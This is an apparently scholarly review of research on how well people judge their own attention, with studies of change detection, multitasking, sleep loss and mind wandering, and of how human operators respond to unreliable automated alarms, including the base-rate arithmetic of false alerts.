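People can misjudge how well they detect changes, even when they have just done the task. Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust (2011), in *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception*, cite an experiment by Scholl, Simons and Levin that measured this indirectly, and used a version of the same method. A picture flickers on and off, and at some point one element starts to change. The viewer clicks on the change when she finds it, then estimates when it began. If it began after 8 seconds and she found it after 20, she missed it for 12 seconds. If she thinks it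 began after 17 seconds, she believes she missed it for only 3. The viewers in Scholl and colleagues' experiment greatly overestimated their performance.

This is better evidence than a prediction about a described scene, because the viewer is judging something she has just done. She also has little reason to boast, because the question is about the picture and not her ability. But the judgement is difficult because she has no direct evidence of when a change began if she didn't see it begin, and "just before I noticed it" is a natural guess. If operators guess the same way, one who finds a valve open will tend to assume it has only just opened and underestimate how long the plant has been in trouble.

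Change detection may also be an unusual case. According to Loussouarn and colleagues, most older research on perceptual judgements found people underconfident, and evidence of overconfidence came later.

McAnally, Morris and Best (2017), in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, used displays much closer to a real monitoring job and found little sign of overconfidence. Ten untrained people looked for three seconds at a mock radar screen showing eight coloured symbols. The screen went blank for a quarter of a second, and then the symbols came back, sometimes with one changed in shape. The viewers said whether anything had changed and then rated how likely they were to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

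They detected 76% of the changes, with an average confidence of 83%. When nothing had changed, they were right 82% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. They were therefore about 7 points overconfident when there was a change and 4 points underconfident when there was not. Neither error was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with only ten people, a real error of 7 points could easily go undetected.

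In a second experiment, another ten people studied only four symbols, for between 1 and 15 seconds or for as long as they liked, and then had to say which one had changed. They needed about 20 seconds of study to get 90% right. This time they estimated their chances of being right both before the change and after answering. Their first estimates were 10 to 12 percentage points too low, and their second were only 3 or 4 points too low.

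The later ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones much better. People who said they were certain after answering were right 98% of the time, and people who said they were purely guessing were right 35% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from chance. People who thought before the change that they would have to guess got 54% right, so they had learned more about the display than they realised.

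Underconfidence can also waste time. When McAnally and colleagues told people to study only as long as they needed to reach a modest target, such as 50% correct, they exceeded the target. At these lower levels of accuracy, they also took about three seconds longer to do as well as people whose study time the computer controlled. The researchers suspect that keeping track of how much one has learned interferes with learning. An operator watching several displays might lose time in the same way if she keeps checking whether she has seen enough of the current one.

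These experiments show that people can accurately judge how well they detect changes on a symbolic display. But the viewers knew what kind of change to look for, and a change occurred in at least a quarter of the trials. McAnally and colleagues suspect, though they did not test any operators, that experienced operators might be more overconfident than novices because a familiar display feels easier to take in.

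### Being right about most answers and wrong about the hit rate

When failures are rare, people can judge accurately how likely each of their answers is to be right and still not know how many failures they miss. The monitor in the earlier example sees 1,000 readings, including 10 faults. She catches 6 of the faults and raises about 10 false alarms, so she is right about roughly 986 readings. If she says she is 99% sure of every answer, her confidence almost matches her accuracy, even though she misses 4 of the 10 faults.

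The monitor's confidence is accurate overall because nearly all the readings she judges are normal. McAnally and colleagues found a mild version of this in the trials where changes were less common. People's average confidence across all answers was within about two percentage points of their accuracy, even though they were 7 points too confident when a change had occurred. So asking a monitor how sure she is of each reading cannot replace asking what share of the faults she expects to catch.

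### Air traffic control

*Individual differences in higher-level cognitive abilities do not predict overconfidence* (2019) compared an objective measure of people's situation awareness in a demanding air traffic control simulation with their own assessment of it. Situation awareness is how well people perceive and understand the information that matters for a task. Participants were less overconfident than those in earlier studies that used simpler laboratory tasks. The researchers suggest that a changing task with frequent feedback corrects people's ideas about how well they are doing.

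Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the studies being compared used different tasks, so something else may have made the difference. Even if feedback is the reason, it may not help someone who monitors automation, because a person watching an automated system seldom learns about a small lapse, whereas an air traffic controller can often see the result of a bad instruction on the screen.

More impulsive people were more overconfident in the simulation, but working memory and attention control did not predict overconfidence. An employer who selects operators for strong attention may therefore get people who miss less but are no more aware of what they miss.

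How researchers ask about situation awareness also matters. McAnally and colleagues cite a comparison in which scores on a widely used rating scale rose with people's confidence and with how well they thought they had performed, but did not correlate with an objective test of what they knew. A supervisor who used such a scale to check on a team would mostly learn how confident its members felt.

### Recognising one's own lapses

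An operator who accurately judges her average performance could still be unable to tell when she is doing badly. In *Confident Failures*, Adam and Vogel (2017) tested this with visual working memory, which keeps what a person has just seen in mind for a few seconds. They showed people a few coloured squares, hid them, and asked for the colour of every one. Performance varies a great deal from one trial to the next, and on many trials people do no better than guessing.

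Adam and Vogel ran four experiments with about 150 people in total. After some trials, they asked people whether their thoughts had wandered or how attentive they had been. In other versions, people marked their confidence in every answer. People remembered fewer colours when they said they had been inattentive, so their reports were somewhat informative. But they recognised only about 28% of the trials on which their memory had failed. If operators did no better, those told to hand over the watch whenever they felt their attention slipping would miss about seven in ten lapses.

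If a researcher picks out the trials where people did worse than they expected, people will look overconfident on those trials, even if their expectations were reasonable overall. To account for this, Kozlova, Adam and Fukuda simulated people with no insight into their own performance in *Prospective and retrospective awareness of moment-to-moment fluctuations in visual working memory performance*. Their real participants bet on how many colours they would get right, and a trial counted as a failure if the bet was higher than the score. Someone who bets at random will fail more often when they happen to bet high, so their bets on failed trials will be higher than usual. In the simulation, bets on failed trials were 0.26 of a colour higher than on the three trials before, compared with 0.12 for the real participants. The participants seem to have had a faint sense that a failure was coming,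 but not enough to make them bet less.

Participants were more aware of their failures after they had answered. On failed trials, they marked fewer answers as high-confidence, unlike the simulated people, but still marked too many given how badly they had done. They then placed lower bets over the next three trials. A second experiment, without feedback, also found weak awareness before a failure and partial awareness during it.

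Partial awareness after the fact could help someone reviewing recordings, who can look again. It is less useful to someone watching a live process, who may have missed the chance to act, or to someone who never saw the signal.

Other experiments suggest that this limited insight does not always go with overconfidence. In *A Metacognitive Perspective of Visual Working Memory With Rich Complex Objects*, people who had to remember pictures of real objects were overconfident on average but moderately good at telling their better answers from their worse ones. *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* examined much shorter lapses. When people search a rapid stream of items for two targets, spotting the first often makes them miss the second if it appears a few tenths of a second later, but they tend to catch it if it comes immediately after the first. People's confidence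 did not reflect this exception, and they were clearly underconfident about the targets they had caught that way. People who cannot sense changes in their attention will be underconfident at some moments and overconfident at others.

### Doing two things at once

The operator of the Tempe test car was looking at her phone, a distraction whose effects drivers can misjudge. In a 2008 experiment by Horrey, Lesch and Garabet, people drove an instrumented car around a closed track while using a phone, and their estimates of how much it had distracted them did not match the measured effects. In some cases, the people who reported the least distraction had the largest drop in performance. A 2009 paper by the same researchers, *Dissociation Between Driving Performance and Drivers' Subjective Estimates of Performance and Workload in Dual-Task Conditions*, also found a mismatch between how drivers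 performed and how they thought they had performed.

Finley, Benjamin and McCarley (2014), in *Metacognition of multitasking*, found that people can also expect a second task to hurt their performance more than it does. Participants used a mouse to keep a cursor on a small target that moved erratically around a circular track. Separately, they practised a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the item one, two or three places earlier. The researchers told them how well they had done on the tracking alone and asked them to predict how well they would do with both tasks together.

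In the first experiment, which had 69 participants, people kept the cursor on the target for about 61% of the time in their last practice block. The supplementary data compare what they then predicted with what happened:

| Memory task done at the same time | Predicted time on target | Actual time on target |
|---|---|---|
| One item back | 50% | 58% |
| Two items back | 42% | 56% |
| Three items back | 34% | 55% |

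People expected to lose between 11 and 27 percentage points but lost between 3 and 6. Their scores on the memory task were slightly higher than in practice, so they did not keep their losses small by neglecting that task. A second experiment with 48 people gave nearly identical figures.

On average, these people did not overrate their ability to multitask. But the correlation between how much performance each person expected to lose and how much they actually lost was close to zero. They knew that multitasking is harmful, but not whether they were among the people it harms most. The near-zero correlation is the part of the result that agrees with the studies of drivers. *Individual preferences for task coordination strategies in multitasking* cites both lines of work as evidence that people may lack insight into their own vulnerability.

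The average bias probably differed partly because a second task lowered performance so little in Finley and colleagues' experiments. Someone who guesses that a second task will lower their score by 15 points will be too pessimistic if it drops by 5 and too optimistic if it drops by 30. People in these experiments had also just seen their own scores, which drivers rarely do. Findings also vary widely on whether people understand how media multitasking affects them, according to the review *Attention in our digital ecosystem*, and in some studies people judged its effects accurately both in advance and afterwards.

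Doing a second task does not necessarily make people worse at judging when they are performing well. In *Resilience of Perceptual Metacognition in a Dual-Task Paradigm*, Konishi and colleagues (2020) had participants do two visual tasks in parallel and rate their confidence in both. After adjusting for how well people did the tasks, the researchers found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as it did when people had only one task. *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* reports something similar for conflicting information, which made people much less accurate in one experiment without making their confidence a worse guide overall.

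This resilience has limits. When people had to follow a moving dot, identify shapes and remember spoken digits all at once, their ratings tracked their performance less closely on all three tasks, even on following the dot, which they did as well as before. They rated stretches of 12 to 21 seconds rather than single answers, so they had to keep track of how well they were doing while they did the tasks. Monitoring an automated system is more like this than like rating one answer at a time.

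### Sleep loss

Tiredness develops over days, which gives people time to get used to it. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, and others went three nights without any sleep. Several times a day, all participants took a test in which they pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared. The researchers counted lapses, which were responses slower than half a second.

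Among people who spent six hours or less in bed, lapses kept increasing throughout the two weeks. By the end, their performance on some tests was as poor as after one or two nights without sleep. Their ratings of how sleepy they felt rose over the first few days and then nearly levelled off, so someone who relied on that feeling would have wrongly concluded that they had adapted.

Van Dongen's participants rated their sleepiness, not their performance, and they might have answered more accurately if asked how many signals they had responded to late. Still, the experiment shows that feeling no sleepier than yesterday is poor evidence of being as alert as yesterday. This is a problem for any workplace that lets night staff decide for themselves whether they are fit to keep watch.

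### Which generalisation survives

The table compares the main studies. Some measured differences between people, not changes in each person's judgement over time, so they cannot show whether people could tell when their attention was good or poor.

| Task | What people judged | Average bias | Could they tell good moments from bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene changes described to them (Levin and colleagues) | Whether they would notice | Far too confident | Not tested |
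| Radar-like displays (McAnally and colleagues) | Whether they would be right, or had been | Accurate or underconfident | Well after answering, poorly before |
| Air traffic control simulation (*Individual differences*) | Their situation awareness | Overconfident, but less than in simpler tasks | Compared people, not moments |
| Remembering colours (Adam and Vogel) | Their attention and their answers | Overconfident | Partly: recognised about 28% of failures |
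| Driving while using a phone (Horrey and colleagues) | How much it affected them | Estimates did not match performance | Compared people, who judged poorly |
| Tracking plus a memory task (Finley and colleagues) | How well they would do at both | Underconfident | Compared people, who judged poorly |
| Two visual tasks at once (Konishi and colleagues) | Whether each answer was right | Not the main question | As well as with one task |
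| Two weeks of short sleep (Van Dongen and colleagues) | How sleepy they felt | Felt little worse as lapses increased | Feeling levelled off, lapses did not |

People sometimes overrate their attention, most of all when they imagine noticing something unexpected, and least when they know what to look for and have just given an answer. The evidence suggests that they have some insight into how well they are paying attention, but too little to recognise many of their own lapses, especially in advance. They also seem to know little about whether they are more easily distracted than other people.

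The failures that matter in a reliable machine are rare and often unexpected, which is closer to the conditions where people overrate themselves. But none of the experiments in the table asked people to rate their confidence during a long watch for rare events. It is reasonable to infer from other tasks that people monitoring machines overestimate the share of failures they catch, though the radar experiments are a good reason not to treat this as certain.

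## Why people overestimate their attention

People usually learn how good they are at something by practicing it, and people who monitor machines for a living get plenty of practice. If they still overestimate their attention, either their experience is misleading or they aren't learning from it. Psychologists have offered several explanations, and more than one may be true. These explanations differ on when people would misjudge their attention and whether feedback would correct the error.

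### Misses that never come to light

Suppose 20 faults occur in a monitor's first year and she catches 12 of them. Two of the 8 she misses are discovered because a part breaks or a colleague spots the problem. The other 6 clear up on their own, or do damage that nobody traces to her shift. She knows of only 14 faults, so her hit rate appears to her to be 86% when it is actually 60%.

More generally, if H is her hit rate and r is the share of her misses that come to light, her apparent hit rate is

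H / [H + r(1 − H)]

This equals H only when every miss comes to light (r = 1). If no misses come to light, the monitor appears to catch every fault, however few she catches. With r at 0.25, as in the example, someone who catches 90% of faults appears to catch 97%, while someone who catches 30% appears to catch 63%, so the record overstates the weaker monitor's performance by more. More experience doesn't correct the error. After ten years like the one in the example, the monitor will know of 140 faults and will have caught 120 of them, which is still 86%, and she will feel surer of that figure.

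A careful monitor who knew that only a quarter of misses come to light could avoid the error by multiplying her 2 known misses by four. She goes wrong only if she assumes that the faults she knows about are the only ones there were. Caputo and Dunning tested whether people make this kind of mistake. Jarrett (2005), in *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns*, reports that they gave hundreds of students tasks such as playing the word game Boggle, finding an artist's name hidden in his paintings, and spotting grammatical errors. The students rated their own performance twice, first knowing only what they had found and then after learning what they had missed. Their second ratings were far more accurate. Boggle players know there are words they haven't found, but the students evidently did not allow enough for them.

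Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments* that people rarely find out that they failed to see a change. People therefore have little opportunity to revise their beliefs about what they see. By contrast, someone who can't remember a name knows it, and tries again or looks the name up. People may even retain some information about a missed item without realizing that they missed anything. In *Knowing what you missed in hybrid visual search*, Mitra and Wolfe (2024) describe an earlier finding that people who had missed an item could pick it out from two options more often than chance, while reporting little or no awareness of having missed anything.

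A monitor who overrates her attention will also be too confident that a quiet display means nothing is wrong, like the operator in the earlier example who saw no warning light. People can sometimes test their senses before drawing such a conclusion. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, describes a shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, and sniffs a mandarin to check that his nose is working before he decides that the shop has none. A monitor who sees no fault usually has no similar way to check her attention, so she may count the quiet shift as another success.

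Hidden misses cannot be the whole explanation, though. McAnally and colleagues gave the viewers of their mock radar screen no feedback, and the viewers still judged their answers fairly accurately. They were less confident when they had seen no change than when they had seen one, which suggests that they knew they might have missed something. The students who said they would notice a vanishing scarf had no record of successes at that task to mislead them, so they must have drawn on some more general idea of what people notice.

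### Mistaken beliefs about vision

People may overestimate their attention because they think that whatever is in view registers automatically. If so, they should expect to notice a change as often when they are busy with something else as when they are looking for it. Beck and colleagues' students predicted similar rates for these two situations when asked about the changing photographs described earlier. People who were looking for changes detected 78% of them, and a separate group of students predicted 71%. Only 38% of people who were searching the picture for a pair of glasses noticed the change, but another group predicted 68%. The students therefore overestimated only how often they would notice changes they weren't looking for.

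The difference was larger in crowded pictures. With four objects in the picture, 96% of answers were right when people were looking for changes, and 65% of the people searching for glasses noticed the change. With ten objects, the figures were 50% and 9%. Students predicted that crowding would make changes harder to notice, but not that it would have a larger effect on people who weren't looking for them.

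These figures may understate how well the students understood the benefit of looking for changes. People who were looking for changes detected only 56% on their first attempt, 18 points more than the people searching for glasses, and then improved with practice. When Beck and colleagues had students predict results for both tasks, so that they could compare them, the students expected a difference of 8 to 14 points. They may therefore have had a reasonable idea of how much looking helps at first, but failed to foresee the effect of practice. Their predictions were still too high for both tasks.

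Yes-or-no predictions might exaggerate people's confidence, so in a third experiment Beck and colleagues asked students what percentage of the changes they would detect. The students predicted 73% if they were looking for changes and 61% if they were searching for glasses. The second figure is well above the 38% who noticed, so at least part of the overestimate is real.

People overestimate how well they would notice changes even when they watch videos of them, so the error can't come only from imagining the changes as more conspicuous than they are. They also overestimate when an hour separates the two views, and noticing a change clearly requires remembering the earlier view. Yet Beck and colleagues report that in related research fewer than 15% of people mentioned memory as an important factor when they explained their predictions, and some said that changes would "just pop out".

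People also commonly believe that if they look at something, they see it. Ortega, Montañes and colleagues tested this belief in *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic*, using magic tricks whose secret happens in plain view. In one trick the magician drops a lighter into his lap, in another a coin slides across a mat, and in a third the backs of a pack of cards turn from blue to red. The researchers tracked the eyes of 69 students. In each trick, at least 70% of those who noticed the secret had seen it out of the corner of the eye. When asked how likely it was that they had moved their eyes to it, these people typically answered 8 on a scale of 1 to 10, while people who had missed the secret answered about 3.

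In a fourth trick, the magician asks the viewer to think of one of five cards, then secretly swaps all five. People who missed the swap were confident that they had looked only at their chosen card, but they had typically looked at four of the five, just like the people who noticed. So people seem to work out where they looked from what they noticed. An operator who reasons this way will assume she missed a warning light because she was looking elsewhere. She may resolve to keep her eyes on the panel, and go on believing that looking at it is enough to notice a warning.

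The magic tricks are better evidence that people misremember where they looked than that they fail to notice what they look at, since 29 of the 31 people who looked directly at the secret in the first three tricks noticed it. The students' main mistake was to underrate peripheral vision. The radiologists who looked straight at a gorilla without reporting it showed how badly looking can fail. Still, the belief that looking is enough is deeply held. One of the magic paper's proofreaders commented that anyone looking at a car would notice it by default. This belief can also affect how people assign blame. *A survey of what legal populations believe and know about inattentional blindness* notes that lawyers and judges deal with drivers, witnesses and doctors who failed to notice something. A court that equates looking with seeing may conclude that a driver who failed to notice a cyclist cannot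 have been watching the road.

People can also underestimate how much the size of a change affects whether viewers notice it. In 2021 experiments, Ortega and colleagues filmed two versions of the card-swapping trick. In the subtle version, only the suits changed, such as from a jack of spades to a jack of clubs. In the obvious one, a mixture of black and red cards became all red. Sixty people who knew about the changes predicted that 41% of viewers would notice the subtle change and 51% the obvious one. Among 80 new viewers, 22.5% noticed the subtle change and 72.5% the obvious one. The predictions were therefore too high for the subtle change and too low for the obvious one. A designer with the same intuitions would put alarms on some faults that operators would notice anyway and leave them off others that operators would miss.

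People may know more about their own attention than they can report. Mazor describes an experiment in which people searched for a red dot, either among blue dots, where it would stand out, or among blue dots and red squares, where it would not. On their first trial, people quickly concluded that there was no red dot among blue ones, however many there were, but took longer when there were also red squares. They must have already known which search would be easy, yet in related work people could not report this knowledge. An operator may therefore scan her panel more sensibly than her answers to a questionnaire would suggest. But when she decides whether she needs an alarm, or a manager decides whether to buy one, they are likely to rely on their explicit beliefs.

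### Detail on demand

Beck and colleagues suggest that people may believe they notice things automatically because they use the world as an external memory. They can inspect any part of a scene the moment they wonder about it, so they feel as if they already have all of it in view. An operator who wonders whether she can see the pressure gauge looks at it and sees it sharply. She can't catch herself not seeing it, because checking means looking. This would give her the impression of seeing the whole panel even if she had never missed a fault.

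If this is right, people should be most overconfident about scenes they seem to take in at a glance, and less so about displays that take effort to read. McAnally and colleagues suggest this as one reason their viewers were not overconfident. The viewers had to work to memorise abstract symbols, and people tend to feel less sure of things that took effort to learn. Ortega and colleagues cite a similar result, that people who spent longer looking for a change were less confident in their ability to detect one.

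Beck and colleagues' own results fit this account less well. Their photographs showed ordinary living rooms and dinner tables, yet students were not overconfident about detecting changes when they imagined looking for them. This may have been luck, since the students predicted about 70% for both tasks and that happened to be close to the truth for one of them. The result with the hour-long gap is also hard to explain, because nobody can inspect a scene that disappeared an hour ago. The account can explain it only if people carry the impression of complete vision over to situations where they have no detail to consult.

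### Lapses that people don't notice

A monitor could understand vision perfectly and still overrate her performance because she doesn't realise how often her mind wanders. Researchers measure mind wandering in two main ways. They can ask people to press a key whenever they notice their thoughts have drifted, which counts self-caught mind wandering. Or they can interrupt people at unpredictable moments and ask where their attention was just beforehand. These interruptions, called thought probes, can catch episodes the person had not noticed.

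Suppose an operator presses a key whenever she notices that her attention has drifted, and probes also ask her at intervals whether she is on task. In a ten-minute watch, she presses the key three times but is off task at 5 of 15 probes, which suggests that she was off task for about a third of the watch, or more than three minutes. The key presses show only that she came back to the task three times. If she judges her attention by the lapses she noticed, she may remember three short distractions, because she was aware of the end of each one but not the beginning. Probes also have limitations, because they depend on honest answers and interrupt the watch.

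Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, tested whether people whose minds wander more as a task goes on also do worse. For ten minutes, 310 students watched digits appear one at a time and had to press a key for every digit except 3, which came up about once in 20 times. They were prompted 15 times during the task to rate how far off task they were. From the first third of the task to the last, accuracy fell by about 7% and ratings of mind wandering rose by about 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48.

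The correlation is substantial, but it doesn't establish that wandering thoughts caused the errors. A student who has just pressed the key for a 3 may infer that she wasn't paying attention, much as the magic audiences inferred where they had looked. Boredom could also have caused both the mind wandering and the errors. Students who reported more motivation had a smaller increase in mind wandering, but their accuracy did not decline reliably less. If mind wandering were the main cause of the decline, we would expect their accuracy to decline less, although a ten-minute task with only 15 targets may be too short to show the difference.

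If lapses become more frequent and people miss many of them, monitors' estimates should be most inflated late in a long watch. However, some evidence suggests that people can sense a loss of attention. In experiments Mazor discusses, people have to say whether a target was present. When the target is hard to see because the image is poor, they often can't tell a miss from a true absence. When they miss it because something else has just taken up their attention, they are less confident in saying that nothing was there. *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* also found that people were better at judging their own answers when their difficulty came from attention than when it came from a degraded image.

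In these experiments the distraction is part of the task, so people have a good idea of when it occurred. Operators have no such cue when they daydream, and in a memory task, people recognised only about 28% of their failures. Unnoticed lapses could therefore plausibly explain why people overrate their attention during a watch they have just finished. They explain much less about predictions for a photograph shown for two seconds, because people hardly have time to daydream.

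### Vanity and general overconfidence

Perhaps people overrate their attention because they overrate themselves, but hidden misses would have the same effect on people with no vanity. Jarrett introduces Caputo and Dunning's work as evidence of an "ego-saving delusion" and notes that incompetent people tend to rate their performance only slightly below that of competent ones. Hidden misses would also produce this pattern. In the earlier example, two monitors who caught 30% and 90% of faults appeared to catch 63% and 97%, so a true gap of 60 points shrank to 34.

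People are as optimistic about what others will notice as about what they will notice themselves. This is good evidence against vanity as the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because people use themselves as a guide to others. In the eye-tracking study and a larger classroom version of it, Ortega and colleagues found that people who had noticed the secret of a trick generally gave others a better chance of noticing it than people who had missed it did. Someone who overestimates her own attention could therefore overestimate everyone else's too.

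Vanity is probably not the main reason people overestimate their attention, because it does not easily explain why their predictions are too high for some tasks but not others. A general tendency to overrate oneself should raise predictions whether or not people are looking for changes, but Beck and colleagues' students were too optimistic only when they were not looking for them. People also underestimate their ability to remember large numbers of pictures, according to research that Beck and colleagues cite, and in some experiments they expect a second task to hurt their performance more than it does. Vanity may matter more at work, where an operator who admits to missing faults could lose her job, than in a laboratory, where students have nothing to gain by boasting.

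### What would separate the explanations

An experimenter could test the effect of hidden misses by inserting known faults into a simulated watch. Monitors would be randomly assigned to hear about all, a quarter or none of their misses, then asked to estimate the share of faults they had caught. If people judge themselves by the catches and misses they know about, their estimates should rise as the experimenter reveals fewer misses, roughly as the formula predicts. Mistaken beliefs about vision should inflate even the estimates people make before the watch begins. Paying people for accurate estimates should reduce boasting but have little effect on honest mistakes. If unnoticed lapses matter, the people who overrate themselves most should be those who are often off task when probed but seldom notice it on their own.

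Mistaken beliefs would be harder to separate from the impression of seeing everything, because the impression may cause the beliefs. An experiment could compare photographs with abstract symbols, making changes equally hard to detect in both. If people were more overconfident about noticing changes in the photographs, that would support the idea that seeing a scene effortlessly makes them overestimate what they notice.

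The explanations also predict different effects of feedback. If people overestimate their attention because they don't learn of their misses, a monitor who is told about every miss should soon estimate her attention accurately, while years of ordinary experience would not correct her. If the cause is mistaken beliefs, feedback might correct them less easily, because she could accept that she missed one fault without concluding that she misses others. In the 2021 experiments by Ortega and colleagues, people who had missed a card change predicted that 3.0 viewers in 10 would notice it, while those who had seen it predicted 5.7. But whether they had noticed the change made no reliable difference to their predictions about the other version of the trick.

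A single miss can also make people too pessimistic. In one group of 40 viewers, 29 noticed the obvious change, but the 11 who missed it predicted that only about 2.5 people in 10 would notice. People monitoring a system would need feedback on many events to learn their real hit rate. If they overestimate their attention because of the impression of complete vision, they would also have to trust that rate over the impression, which will return the next time they look at the panel. If the cause is unnoticed lapses, feedback could teach them how many faults they miss without helping them recognise when they are missing one.

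## Responding to automated alerts

With an alert system, a person monitoring a machine doesn't have to notice a fault herself, but she still has to decide whether to believe an alert and how closely to watch when there isn't one. Both decisions depend on how good the alert system is and how well she thinks she watches.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to an alert system. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means not acting or checking while the system is silent. Suppose a pilot has a warning light for ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. She complies if she turns on the carburettor heat when the light comes on, and she relies on the light if she doesn't check the temperature gauge because the light is off. A person can do one without the other. For example,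 someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast may ignore it when it sounds but still sleep soundly when it doesn't.

The two responses should depend on different probabilities, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that there is a fault when the alert sounds. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value (NPV), the chance that there is no fault when it is silent. If H and F are the alert system's own hit and false alarm rates, and p is the share of checks in which there is a real fault, then

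PPV = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

NPV = (1 − F)(1 − p) / [(1 − F)(1 − p) + (1 − H)p]

When faults are rare, the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real, can be very low even if the system is good. Suppose a system makes 10,000 checks, 10 of which involve a real fault. With a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%, it will raise about 9.5 true alerts (95% of 10) and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,990), so fewer than 5% of its alerts are real.

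The next table shows what happens to this system if its designers reduce its false alarms or if it starts to miss half the faults.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real | Chance of a fault when silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 1 in 19,600 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 49% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | 2% | 2.4% | 1 in 2,000 |

More false alarms make an alert much weaker evidence of a fault but hardly weaken silence as evidence that all is well. A sensible person would therefore comply with alerts less but rely on silence as much as before. In this example, missed faults make silence ten times as dangerous, which is a good reason to rely on it less. They also lower the PPV somewhat, because there are fewer true alerts for the same number of false ones.

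To make half the alerts real, designers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about a twentieth of its current level. Catching more faults would not be enough, because even a hit rate of 100% would leave the share of real alerts below 5%. But an alert that is probably false can still be useful, because in the first row it raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 22.

### How false alarms damage reliance

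People do not keep the two responses as separate as they should. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge failed, meaning its value left a safe range. It failed in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no help. A second had a perfect aid that spoke a word aloud at every failure. The other two groups had aids that were right in only 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

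| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.2 | 0.4 seconds |
| 32 false alarms | 2.0 | 1.9 seconds |
| 32 misses | 2.6 | 0.9 seconds |

Misses did not affect compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were slower than students with no aid.

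The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. Surprisingly, their tracking error on the joystick task in the seconds before any alert averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. They were evidently watching the gauge when they didn't need to, so false alarms had damaged reliance as well as compliance. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically reliable, since each group had only seven or eight people, but the difference between the false-alarm-prone group and the perfect-aid group was.

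Dixon and colleagues suggest that because people notice false alarms more easily than misses, false alarms lead them to conclude that the whole system is bad. Wiczorek and colleagues tested a version of this idea by making misses as easy to notice as false alarms. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, a red or green light indicated whether to expect one, and afterwards the students learned whether they had been right. Even so, false alarms had a wider effect than misses. Students complied with red lights to the same degree whether green lights were right 75% or 95% of the time. But when red lights were right only 75% of the time, students gave no weight to green ones, even though 90% of the green lights were correct.

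The two kinds of error were equally visible in this experiment, so visibility cannot be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues think people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm. Someone with that fear would respond to any loss of trust by watching more closely themselves.

### How good an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an automated aid must be to be better than none, using 16 studies that compared people with and without an imperfect aid. They concluded that an aid tends to lower performance if it is right less than about 70% of the time, with a margin of error from 63% to 77%. In *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the American aviation regulator, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including comparisons and a better measure of effect size. They put the threshold at 65%,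 but with a much wider margin of error, from 39% to 72%.

The evidence may not support a general threshold, even with that margin. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid came from two studies by one research group, one of which was the joystick experiment. The other ten studies found no harm from the aid, so they don't show a threshold.

The percentage of correct responses is also a poor measure of an alert system when faults are rare. The system with 200 false alerts is right in 98% of its 10,000 checks, far above either threshold, because it is correctly silent in nearly all of them. An alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.9%. Rein and colleagues met this problem when they assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Its accuracy was well above their threshold if they counted its correct silences about a large set of aircraft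 pairs that never came into conflict, and well below if they didn't count correct silences. They considered using the PPV instead, but found no reliable relationship between the PPV and how much an aid helped.

### Ignored alarms

Alerts in hospitals and in computer security are often as unreliable as the base-rate calculation suggests. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite studies in which between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. Nurses in intensive care may face 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. The paper also cites figures from the company Vectra AI for security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. These teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and report that 83% are false. If the neglected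 alerts were real as often as the rest, about 500 real ones would go unhandled every day. Teams presumably choose which alerts to neglect more carefully than that, but doing so requires them to guess which ones matter without investigating them.

In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target, although its new detection software had raised an alarm. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that a team in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to the security centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Most security centres also switch it off, because they fear that a false alarm will disrupt the business.

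Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security workers and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey participants agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% false positive rate in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. Others gave much lower figures, including a survey participant who said that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate.

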